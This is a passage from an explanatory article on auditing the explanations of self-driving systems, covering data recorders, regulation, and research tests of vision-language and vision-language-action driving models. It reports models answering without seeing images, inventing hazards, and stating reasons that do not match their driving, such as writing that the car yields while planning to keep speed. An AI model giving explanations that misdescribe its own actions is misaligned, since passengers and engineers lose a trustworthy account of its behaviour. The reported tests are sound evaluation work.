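The audit is harder to apply to an end-to-end system because engineers may have only an auxiliary output, such as Tesla's drawings of detected objects, to compare with the explanation. Regulators are still discussing such systems, and Japan's update to a UN working group lists explainability and finding the root causes of failures among the main topics, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

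### Who can get the records

Outsiders usually need the company's cooperation or a regulator's powers to see a car's logs, and the recorders that current rules require are not designed for checking explanations.

Many ordinary cars have an event data recorder, which stores a short period of data around a crash. According to Chen and Hynd (2025) in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, these recorders typically store data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may not set them off. A version of the EU's rules on EUR-Lex, since amended, also excludes the location, date and time of the event from the recorded data. Without the time, it is difficult to match the data to a message on a screen.

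Under a broader UN requirement, automated vehicles will have to record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight (UN News, 2026). The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the text, Regulation No. 185, in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs), but it is not yet in force. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will take effect after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object.

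The required recorder is called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, or DSSAD. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, it logs the times of certain events, such as when someone switches the automated system on. When something like a collision triggers it, it also stores more continuous data, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information. The summary does not list the messages shown to passengers, so an auditor might have to obtain those separately.

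A proposed amendment would require camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In Tempe, that would have covered the whole period from the first radar detection to the impact. The June text further changed the recording specifications, as GlobalAutoRegs notes, so the final interval may differ.

Images help only if someone can identify the objects in them. *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo, 2026), the organisers' description of a June 2026 conference talk, calls the resolution that investigators need an unresolved question. A blurred image may show that someone was in the road but not whether that person was riding a bicycle or pushing one.

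The working group on recorders approved definitions for "detected objects" in February 2026 but left near misses to a second phase, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If a car misclassifies a cyclist and passes safely, the recorder may therefore store no detailed data. Most of the 1,000 events in the worked example would be missing for the same reason. The recorder is much more useful for investigating a crash than for estimating how often explanations are wrong.

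Access to the data will also be limited. Chen and Hynd write that authorised parties should be able to retrieve it in a secure, standard format. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* similarly calls for an interface that follows a publicly available standard. In cars with manual controls, the display must also show when the automated system was switched on or off. An occupant could use this to help establish who was driving, but not to find out how the software classified a cyclist. UN officials may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

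These rules do not automatically bind the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a parallel global regulation would apply there only after the country's own rule-making. American companies already have to report certain crashes, and NHTSA has asked to renew a streamlined version of that requirement for three years.

Consumer Reports (2026) wants the crash reports to include more context, such as whether the car used remote assistance and how many miles the fleet drove. It also wants state and local authorities to keep their access to safety data. Information about remote assistance would help explain incidents like the one in Austin, and mileage would make it possible to calculate crash rates. But an auditor would still need the logged class of each object to check an explanation.

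Voluntary standards come closer to what an auditor needs. SAE, an engineering body, recommends collecting 39 data elements meant to show what the system "saw" and "did" in its *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles*. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) warns that the driving system could be the only witness to a collision.

Omeiza discusses a hypothetical case of this kind, the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road alone, and nobody else sees it. Omeiza argues that the car's explanation could help investigators if they could be sure it was correct and faithful. But they would need the underlying records to be sure.

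### What an outsider can do without the logs

An outsider can still measure scene accuracy by filming the screen and the road together. Euro NCAP, which rates cars for safety, describes equipment that is a useful model in *On-Road Evaluation Sensing System & Guidance* (2026). It designed the equipment to compare a car's speed-limit display with real road signs. One camera faces forward, one faces the dashboard, and two film the road beside the front wheels. A satellite positioning receiver and a roof-mounted lidar record the car's movement and surroundings, and every video frame has a timestamp in milliseconds.

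The equipment would need some changes to audit explanations. Euro NCAP requires the front camera to capture readable speed-limit signs 5 to 20 metres ahead, but a car may respond to a cyclist much farther away. The auditor would also need to record any spoken messages. Testers can fit a lidar to a car they control, but an ordinary robotaxi passenger could use only cameras inside the cabin.

In the worked example, an outsider using this method could measure the 93% scene accuracy and find the 70 explanations that do not match the road, but could not measure the 96% record accuracy or identify the 20 hidden misperceptions. If the screen also draws detected objects, the outsider can check the drawing against the message, but would have to rely on the company to confirm that the drawing comes from the perception record.

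A company could allow a fuller audit without handing over all its logs. An outside auditor would film a set of rides, choose events from the video, and only then ask for the object class, position and confidence the software logged at those times. Choosing the events first would prevent the company from supplying only the cases in which its software had been right.

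## Testing whether an explanation depends on what the cameras show

On a busy street, the explanation "Slowing for the vehicle ahead" will often be right by chance, even if the model that wrote it didn't use the camera image. Auditors who compare explanations with what was on the road will count these guesses as successes. A tester can catch them by changing the image, asking the same question again and checking whether the answer changes when it should. This requires access to the model that writes the explanations, but not to the car's logs.

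### How a model can explain a road it cannot see

A vision-language model converts an image into tokens, the units of data a language model reads, and puts them in front of the question. It then writes its answer one token at a time. As *BTS* (2026) points out, the language model inside it is complete, so it still produces an answer if someone removes the image tokens. The same network can therefore give two sets of probabilities for the next token:

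$$p_{\text{vis}} = \text{softmax}\, f(I, x, y_{<t}) \qquad p_{\text{blind}} = \text{softmax}\, f(\varnothing, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $I$ is the image, $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and softmax turns the network's raw scores $f$ into probabilities. Suppose a model has written "The car is stopping for a" and gives "pedestrian" a probability of 60% with the image and 58% without it. The image has almost no effect on the probability of that word. If the probability without the image were 5%, the word would depend mostly on the image.

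Models can guess well because their training text contains a lot about roads. Cars stop at crossings for pedestrians and at junctions for red lights, so a question that mentions a crossing already suggests an answer.

### Answers to black images

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, measured how well a vision-language model (VLM) can do by guessing. Their benchmark, DriveBench, contains 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs. They tested 12 models in 17 settings: clean images, images degraded in 15 ways (such as by fog, motion blur or a failed camera), and a text-only setting in which every image was black.

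Some questions were about how an object was moving and had three answer choices, so random guessing would score about 33%. People got 93.3% right with clean images.

| Model | Correct with clean images | Correct with black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
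| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of these seven models, including GPT-4o, scored about as well with black images as with real ones. GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL had almost the same score with clean images, so you couldn't tell from that score that GPT-4o didn't need the images. The larger Qwen2-VL fell below chance with black images, perhaps because it often declined to pick an answer, which would have been sensible.

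The questions helped the models guess by giving the camera's name and the object's position in the picture, which are clues to where the object is going. Xie and colleagues took their material from DriveLM, a set of driving questions in which "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about what the test car would do next. They rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but they also favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer from a single frame, which may have kept some that it could guess.

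Damaged images made people much less accurate but barely changed the accuracy of most models. When the researchers mentioned the damage in the question, for instance by referring to a snowy day, many models became less accurate and some answered that they could not tell. Some models could apparently detect the damage but reported it only when the question mentioned it.

All of these models are more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but testers can still apply the method to newer models. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), which is not about driving, removing the images hardly changed three newer models' scores on some tasks but lowered them by up to 60 percentage points on others. One model scored 100% on a multiple-choice task without images because the task's fixed layout revealed the answer. A high score without images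 can therefore be a sign of a badly designed test or of a model that doesn't use the images it is given.

### Scores that reward the wrong object

Researchers often grade driving explanations with BLEU and ROUGE, as Omeiza did. BLEU counts the short runs of words that an explanation shares with a reference sentence. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that series has $L$ words, and the explanation and the reference have $c$ and $r$ words, a common form of the score is

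$$F = \frac{2L}{c + r}$$

Suppose the reference is "The car is slowing because a cyclist is ahead in its lane".

| Explanation | ROUGE-L | Right object? |
|---|---|---|
| "The car is slowing because a vehicle is ahead in its lane" | 0.92 | No |
| "Braking for the bike in front" | 0.22 | Yes |

The sentence that misclassifies the cyclist scores about four times as high as the correct one.

Xie and colleagues saw a similar problem. They used a GPT model to judge the content of answers, and it gave very different marks to answers that all had ROUGE-L scores of around 0.2. A model trained on DriveLM's answers beat the others by a wide margin on ROUGE-L, but the judge ranked it below GPT-4o and the larger Qwen2-VL. The researchers concluded that training had mostly taught the model the answer template.

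That makes gains in these scores hard to interpret. In *DriveSafe* (2026), training raised a model's BLEU-4 score from 10.55 to 60.38, but the model may have learned to describe risks more accurately, to copy the style of the references, or both. The scores can also be too low. In *FSDAM* (2025), three experienced drivers gave 30 explanations an average of 4.53 out of 5 for being grounded in the scene, although the method's BLEU scores were only 0.28 to 0.37.

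A judge model can grade answers more accurately if it has enough information. In one DriveBench example, the judge scored an answer 86 out of 100 when it had only the marking scheme and the reference answer. The score fell to 65 when the judge also had the question, and to 60 when it had a description of the object too.

Judges can still give points to answers with serious omissions. In another DriveBench scene, with simulated water on the lens, the reference answer listed a cyclist and a red light ahead. The DriveLM model listed four cars and left out the cyclist and the light, yet it received 40 points out of 100, half of them for clarity and grammar. GPT-4o also left out the cyclist and received 60.

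*Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) describes a better-informed judge, which receives the images, the correct labels and an expert's account of the danger. Checking an answer for self-consistency is a weaker substitute. *Cross-Stage Coherence in Hierarchical Driving VQA* (2026) warns that its own rule-based check can favour a plan that includes both "brake to a stop" and "keep going at the same speed". If an explanation names a cyclist, the tester should score the object's class separately from the wording, as in an audit against the perception record.

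### Changing the weather and the question

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Moondream, SmolVLM, PaliGemma, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OV. They used 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. They replaced images with blank ones, added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes, and reworded or negated the questions. They also asked where other road users were at junctions.

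When given blank images, the models often recommended an action confidently and sometimes refused to answer. Gangisetty and colleagues describe performance without images as strong, but the main paper gives no accuracy figures for it. When asked for reasons, some models cited wet roads or blocked sightlines that were not in the picture. The researchers chose these cases because the models had already failed on them, so the examples do not show how often models invent hazards.

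When the weather changed, the models changed their answers in 29.2% of cases on average, ranging from 13.4% for Moondream to 39.3% for PaliGemma. An unchanged answer is suspicious if the question is about headlights or speed, but it can be correct if the question is about whether a pedestrian is present, since fog does not add or remove pedestrians. A higher rate of change is not necessarily better, because a model that answered by tossing a coin would change half its answers. PaliGemma changed its answers most often but got only 66.7% of the weather questions right, compared with 78.3% for LLaVA-OV. A better measure would use only edits that should change the answer and check that the new answer is correct.

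Some models were also biased toward yes or toward no. On the weather questions, Moondream was right 76.0% of the time when the correct answer was yes but only 46.5% when it was no. SmolVLM had the opposite bias, scoring 43.8% when the answer was yes and 85.8% when it was no. If a passenger asked a model like Moondream "Are we slowing for a cyclist?", a yes would be weak evidence that there was one.

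Rewording a weather question without changing its meaning left 79% to 87% of answers unchanged. Most models handled negation much worse, with five of the six scoring between 36.6% and 52.2% on negated questions, where guessing would score 50%. Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.4%. On the junction questions about positions and plans, rewording that kept the meaning left only 55% to 61% of answers unchanged.

The study is recent, but it tested small models from 2024 and 2025. Its results are a reason for caution about models that a developer might run inside a car at low cost, but they are weak evidence about the largest current models.

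### Models trained to drive

Even a model trained on driving data might not use the images. When DriveBench replaced the camera images with black ones, the DriveLM model's planning score fell only from 68.7 to 65.2, though its prediction score fell from 44.3 to 4.7.

Newer models seem to use the images more than DriveBench suggested. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) added glare, fog, motion blur or lens obstructions to the images given to five models, including NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. On questions from French driving-theory tests, many of which a model can answer partly from general knowledge, no kind of damage lowered accuracy by much more than two percentage points. On questions about particular objects in a scene, glare lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5% and Alpamayo's from 50.0% to 45.1%, so the models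 must have been getting some of those answers from the images.

Under glare, Qwen3.5's average gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 49.5 to 63.4 points. Accuracy fell by about the same amount, which suggests that the model's confidence did not fall with it.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning text of three VLAs in a driving simulator. Each scene contained one important feature, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light. Three language models labelled what the text mentioned and what was made up, and their majority labels agreed almost perfectly with a person's on 200 samples.

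| Reasoning text | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a pedestrian in the car's lane, 10 to 20 metres ahead | 25.4% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| Invents something in the same situation | 59.8% | 19.9% | 17.7% |
| Gives the right colour for a red light less than 10 metres away, when it mentions the light | 54.0% | 72.1% | 87.3% |

ORION mentioned the pedestrian every time the car was within 10 metres of them, but by then a car has little room to stop. At medium range, it mentioned red lights more often than the Alpamayo models did, but close to the light it got the colour wrong almost half the time, an error that a test counting only mentions would have missed.

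The models also differed in what they invented. ORION mostly invented vehicles, while the Alpamayo models often described a real vehicle but invented its behaviour, for example by writing that a car stopped in the next lane was overtaking. An audit that checked only the class of each object would not catch this error.

The comparison is unfair to Alpamayo because ORION was trained in this simulator, whereas both Alpamayo models were trained on real roads and would probably describe real images better. The scenes included no cyclists, and Gangisetty and colleagues do not separate their results by type of road user, so neither study shows whether models' explanations are less accurate for cyclists than for pedestrians.

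Developers can filter out some invented details by comparing several descriptions of the same scene. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025) converted captions from three small models into numerical representations and picked the caption closest to the consensus (*A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*). The chosen caption contained no invented details 87% of the time. But models trained on similar text may make the same wrong guess, and this method would then select it.

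### When "cannot tell" is the right answer

A yes-or-no test can penalise honest replies. Gangisetty and colleagues left unclear replies out of their accuracy figures, so a model got no credit for declining to answer a question about a blank image.

In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) wrote 20,151 questions and paired each with two sets of real images. One set contained enough evidence to answer the question. The other lacked something necessary, such as the earlier frames that show whether a car is moving, so the correct response was to abstain.

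Five models without special training still answered in 30% to 71% of the cases that lacked evidence. Qwen3-VL (8B) answered 83.2% of the questions about motion correctly when it had the evidence, so it would have looked competent in a test that always provided the evidence. But it both answered correctly with the evidence and abstained without it on only 1.1% of those questions.

The researchers then trained two of the models on such pairs. Afterward, both answered without enough evidence less than 2% of the time, and their accuracy with full evidence rose above 80%. Developers can therefore reduce bluffing, but the improvement might not extend to a dirty lens or an unfamiliar city, because the test scenes, though new to the models, came from the same dataset and the researchers removed evidence in the same ways.

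### Whether edited images are a fair test

If a tester hides a pedestrian behind a black rectangle, the model may react to the rectangle. To reduce this problem, *What Do They See?* (2026) describes using an image-editing model to remove one object and fill the gap with realistic background. *SparseWAM* (2026) describes adding pedestrians to driving images and removing the vehicle ahead. But it warns that an edit can leave part of the target visible or alter other road users without any sign that it has failed.

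In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) ask a model a question about an image, have it explain its answer, edit something the explanation cites, and ask again. In one driving scene, they turned a red light green and then replaced a grey car with a person holding a bicycle. An automatic check accepts an edit if it changes more than 10% of the target area and less than 30% of the rest of the image. The second limit is generous, since an edit could alter a quarter of the background and still pass. Even so, two people judging whether the edits were valid agreed with the automatic check in 90% and 95% of cases.

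Some edits should change the model's explanation but not its answer. If the model's answer is "stop" because of a red light and a pedestrian, and the tester removes the pedestrian, the answer is still correct, but the new explanation must no longer mention the pedestrian. On the 80 driving questions, six models scored between 0.47 and 0.65, where 1 means that both the answer and the explanation fitted the image after every edit. Across all the questions, the models were better at updating their answers than their explanations, and sometimes still cited evidence that was no longer in the image.

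Testers can avoid editing by finding real scenes that look alike. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes and asked models for the best driving decision in each scene. If a model is right about single scenes with probability $a$ and its errors are independent, it should get both scenes in a pair right with probability $a^2$, or 36% of the time at 60% accuracy. Almost all the models scored below $a^2$, which suggests that the scenes' shared appearance misled them, although 60 pairs give only a rough estimate.

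### What a pass leaves open

Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues treat failing the test as evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing means only that their edits exposed no inconsistency. A model might respond correctly when a pedestrian is edited out of a sunny street scene, yet still mention a nonexistent pedestrian in a night scene.

These tests also check only the model that wrote the explanation, not the driving software. The caption model in Case C could pass all of them by declining to describe a black image, no longer mentioning the cyclist when a tester removed them from the image, and mentioning a pedestrian when a tester put one in the cyclist's place. The results still wouldn't reveal that the driving software was tracking the cyclist as a vehicle.

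With a VLA, the tester can also check whether the path changes. If removing a cyclist changes the text but not the path, the cyclist probably did not determine the path. Manalu and colleagues tested this by removing the object cited in a model's reasoning text and examining both the new text and the new path.

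## Testing whether the driving follows from the stated reason

A VLA's reasoning text and path can agree even if the model worked out each one separately from the camera images. A tester can check for this in two ways.

One test is to keep the images and change the words. If the tester replaces "Slow down for the cyclist ahead" with "Keep speed, the road is clear" and the path still has the car slowing in the same way, the words did not determine the slowing. The other test is to remove the cyclist from the images and see whether the text and the path both change.

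A model can pass either test and fail the other. Its driving might follow the text closely even when the text describes a cyclist who isn't there. Or it might slow for real cyclists and describe them accurately without using the text to drive. That would be good enough for a passenger who reads "Slowing for a cyclist", because the message is about the cyclist's effect on the car. An engineer who wants to treat the text as a record of how the model reached its decision would also need the text to have affected the driving.

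### Changing the words

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST published the broadest set of these tests. They tested four VLAs: Alpamayo 1.5, its predecessor Alpamayo R1, ORION and AutoVLA. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 events from NVIDIA's recordings of real driving.

In each scene, the researchers let the model write its reasoning text, edited the text, and had the model compute a path from the edited version. They used five edits:

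- deleting the text;
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length;
- rewriting the decision, for example by changing a nudge to the left into a nudge to the right;
- negating the decision with a template, so that stopping for a pedestrian became carrying on because the path was clear;
- swapping in the decision from another scene.

Deletion and filler test whether the model needs meaningful text at all. The other edits test whether it responds to a change in meaning.

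Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so the researchers also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning. They measured the effect of an edit $T$ in a scene $s$ as

$$\Delta_T(s) = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path the model computes from its own text, $a_T$ is the path after the edit, and $a_{\text{para}}$ is the path after the paraphrase. $D$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the edit is 0.6 metres.

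To compare models, the researchers divided this effect by the effect of blanking the cameras, which moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 3.28 metres. An effect of 0.6 metres would be about 18% of that. The table gives each of the four models' results as a percentage of its own camera effect.

| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | Negated | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |
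| Alpamayo R1, NVIDIA | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |

Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. Deleting its text had no more effect than paraphrasing it, so the model can apparently plan its usual path without the text, but text with a different meaning can change that path.

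AutoVLA and ORION responded more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different meaning. Rewriting ORION's decision changed its path no more than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo R1 responded to rewritten decisions but hardly at all to negated or swapped ones, so a tester who tried only one kind of edit could have concluded either that its driving followed from its stated reason or that it didn't.

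### How large an effect of 19% is

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning and the driving are weakly linked. Their percentages may understate the link because blanking the cameras is a drastic change. A model that cannot see the road may plan to drive straight off a bend, whereas changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move the path only a metre or two. Even a model that followed its text perfectly could therefore score far below 100%.

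After subtracting the effect of a paraphrase, rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres and its endpoint by 2.09 metres, which is more than half the width of a typical traffic lane.

The measure also ignores direction. A path that moves half a metre the wrong way after an edit gets the same score as one that moves half a metre the right way. A stricter test would check whether the new path carries out the manoeuvre the edited text describes.

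Nguyen and colleagues come closer to this in *VLADriveBench*. They checked whether reasoning text described the scene correctly, and they also replaced the text while models drove in a simulator. On an empty street, text about a pedestrian reduced the distance that Alpamayo 1.5 planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres, while text about accelerating increased it by 0.08 metres. Reinserting the model's own text by the same method changed nothing, so the insertion itself was not the cause.

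These small changes add up when a car plans repeatedly. With text about a stopped car inserted at every step, after 5.9 seconds the simulated car had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal. Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of this effect as an upper bound, because Alpamayo 1.5 was trained on real roads and probably relied more on the text when the simulator's images were unfamiliar. The direction of the changes is still good evidence that the meaning of the text can influence the model's driving.

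The researchers placed a pedestrian near the kerb, where the model would normally stop, and inserted text describing a clear road. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, and in three of four when the pedestrian stood in the middle of the lane. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. These few trials suggest that an invented detail in the text can cause a crash if the path depends on the text.

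### Agreement without causation

Comparing only each model's text with its driving could have ranked these models in the wrong order. Within 10 metres of the important object, ORION's text and speed agreed 76% to 98% of the time, depending on the scene, and Alpamayo 1.5's agreed 47% to 100% of the time. Some of Alpamayo 1.5's scores were low because it slowed early and was already crawling while its text still called for slowing.

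Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether ORION's text caused its driving. They took a passage that ORION had written when it braked and inserted it throughout a different drive. The passage shortened the planned path at 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. But the same words shuffled into nonsense had almost exactly the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" nearly doubled it, so the passage's meaning did not explain the effect. This fits the KAIST result, in which rewriting ORION's decision made no difference.

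In *Lost in Fog*, NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog or lighting changes to the images in 1,996 driving scenes and gave them to Alpamayo R1. When the model's stated reason changed, its path changed 5.3 times as much as when the reason stayed the same. An engineer could therefore use a change in the stated reason as a warning that the path may be unreliable. However, poor images can alter both outputs, so the correlation doesn't show that the path followed from the stated reason.

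Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that Alpamayo R1's path errors were 11.8% smaller on average when it wrote reasoning text than when they suppressed the text. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning "functional" if it improves performance, and point out that functional reasoning need not be faithful.

### Removing the object named in the text

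For their second test, Manalu and colleagues identified the object cited in each model's text as a reason for its action. They erased that object from every camera view in which it appeared and ran the model again. They produced edited images for 157 objects cited in Alpamayo 1.5's text, 164 in Alpamayo R1's and 104 in AutoVLA's. They did not include ORION in this test.

To choose an editing tool, the researchers had five people rate three tools on realism and on how well each removed the object and its visual traces. The best tool averaged 4.61 out of 5. The researchers also discarded edits that left clues, such as the red glow of a removed vehicle's tail lights.

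After the removals, none of the models wrote as if the missing object were still there. This is encouraging because, in other tests, some general-purpose models kept citing evidence that researchers had removed.

The paths did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's first explanation was that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. After the removal, its explanation was that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right. Its path stayed almost the same, so at least one of the explanations misdescribed the manoeuvre.

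The example shows that removing an object can change the explanation without a matching change in the driving, but Manalu and colleagues found these mismatches by inspecting the outputs and do not report how often they occurred.

Foutter and colleagues did the reverse, using an AI image editor to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 real scenes from German roads. Alpamayo 1.5's text was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9% of cases, and its path was appropriate in 15.4%. The model identified the hazard in its text and responded accordingly in its path in only 4.6% of cases, or about three scenes. In one scene with an added cyclist, it wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without slowing.

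These percentages probably understate how well the model handles real hazards, because its training included no AI-generated images. Another AI model, Gemini, did the grading. The cyclist scene is still a useful warning for anyone who displays reasoning text, because a passenger would read that the car was yielding while it kept its speed.

### Left, right and bends in the road

The KAIST researchers also ran a simpler check that needed no edits. Whenever a model's text described a move to the left or right, they looked at which side its path ended on.

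| Model and scenes | Ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo R1, NVIDIA | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 71 of 155 | 46% |

On this measure, the stated direction matched the path no more often than a coin toss would for either Alpamayo model. Manalu and colleagues describe Alpamayo 1.5 as contradicting itself in the other 84 scenes. But their measure uses only the path's final sideways position and ignores the lane, so a car following a bend in the road can count as moving sideways.

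Over a distance $d$, a gentle bend of radius $R$ moves the end of a path sideways by about

$$y \approx \frac{d^2}{2R}$$

At 50 km/h, a car covers about 89 metres in the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo path. Even a bend with a radius of two kilometres, which most people would barely notice, would move the endpoint sideways by about 2 metres, which can easily be more than a nudge does. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* defines an in-lane nudge as a temporary offset that does not cross the lane lines, so the car may have returned to the centre before the path ends.

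*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives a clear example of driving that matches the explanation when measured relative to the lane, but seems to contradict it when measured from the car's initial heading. Alpamayo 1.5's explanation was that it would nudge left because a bin was sticking out into its lane. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left. Its path still ended 6.58 metres to the right of its initial heading because the lane curved to the right.

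If most stated moves were small nudges and the roads bent left and right about equally often, the endpoint measure could come out near 50% even if every explanation were correct. The result of 71 out of 155 is therefore poor evidence that Alpamayo 1.5's driving usually contradicts its explanations.

However, bends may not explain everything. The median endpoint for "left" texts was only 0.01 metres from the median for "right" texts. Bends in both directions should roughly cancel out across many scenes, so lasting moves to the left and right should have produced a larger gap. Temporary nudges might not have produced one. Telling these possibilities apart would require lane positions along the whole path.

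AutoVLA's high score also needs careful interpretation. Its median endpoints on DriveLM were 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that many of its texts described turns at junctions or other large manoeuvres. Those are much easier to detect from an endpoint. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, which could determine both the text and the path, so the path can match the text without depending on it. The edits to the wording suggest that the path depends only slightly on the text's meaning.

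Yu and colleagues provide a better estimate of how often Alpamayo 1.5's text and path disagree. They collected 150 pairs of text and path from simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They set aside 50 pairs whose text was unreliable, mostly because it described the scene incorrectly. They checked the remaining 100 using video and an overhead view of the path, and judged that the path did not match the stated manoeuvre in 26 of them.

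This figure covers speed as well as direction and excludes unreliable texts, so it isn't directly comparable with the KAIST result. It suggests that mismatches occur, but less often than the endpoint measure implies. They can also matter for safety, because 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

Information about the lane also made automatic checking more accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 15 of the 74 matching pairs as mismatches when it had only the path's coordinates and motion data, but only 4 when it also had the car's position relative to the lane. A company that checks reasoning text against paths should therefore include the shape of the road in the data it gives the checker.

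### Detecting an obstacle without avoiding it

A model can recognise an obstacle and mention it in its text but still plan to drive into it. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, an October study of Alpamayo 1.5, consider three possible causes:

- availability: the model's internal representation contains no usable information about the obstacle;
- action-side sufficiency: the part of the model that generates paths cannot produce a safe response;
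- action authority: the information is there and the model can produce a safe response, but the information has too little influence on the path.

To test availability, the researchers placed stationary obstacles 8 to 30 metres ahead of a simulated car and made a copy of each scene with only the obstacle removed. They trained a simple decoder to tell the two versions apart from the model's internal representation of the images. The decoder's AUC was 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is the probability that the decoder gives a higher score to a random scene with an obstacle than to a random scene without one.

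The information was therefore available, although a decoder's success does not prove that the model was using it. Yet 58.1% of the paths sampled from the model entered the obstacle's space. At the shortest distance, most paths included braking, but it came too late.

The problem persisted when the model could keep replanning as it approached. In 13 of 24 simulated scenes where the car had to brake for a vehicle that stopped ahead, it slowed down but still hit the vehicle. In a similar test with a stationary vehicle, gentle braking of no more than 1.4 metres per second squared would have been enough to stop.

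The researchers then removed or replaced different inputs to find out what the planned speed depended on. They used 120 recordings of unusual events on real roads, such as roadworks and crowds of pedestrians. Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. The pattern was similar in 120 recordings of more ordinary driving, where swapping the reasoning text had the smallest effect of any change they tried. The cameras mattered much more for steering.

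In another experiment, the text and the driving seem even less connected. The researchers turned a stopped car 8 metres ahead sideways across the lane. The share of texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance increased by only 0.41 metres.

Cercola and colleagues treat this result only as supporting evidence, because turning the car changed the images as well as the text. The result is also less conclusive because in most paths at this distance the autonomous vehicle was already braking almost to a stop, which left little room for the planned distance to shrink. A broadside car also takes up less of the lane's length, so if its centre stayed in the same place, its nearest edge was farther away and a slightly longer path might have been reasonable.

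Before the researchers turned the car, only about a tenth of the texts called for a stop, even though a stopped vehicle was blocking the lane 8 metres ahead. An engineer relying on the texts could have concluded that the model had failed to detect the danger, although the decoder could detect it almost perfectly.

### Correcting the path

Cercola and colleagues still had to find out whether the model was capable of braking safely. Alpamayo 1.5 generates a path by starting with random values and refining them in a series of steps. The researchers added a correction to each step:

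$$P_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{old}} + h\,u - \lambda\,\nabla E$$

Here $P_{\text{old}}$ is the unfinished path before a step and $P_{\text{new}}$ is the path after it. The term $u$ is the change the model would make on its own, given its inputs and how far the refinement has progressed, and $h$ is the step size. The penalty $E$ grows as the path goes further beyond a safe stopping point, which depends on the obstacle's position and size. Subtracting the gradient $\nabla E$ moves the path in a direction that reduces the penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this correction.

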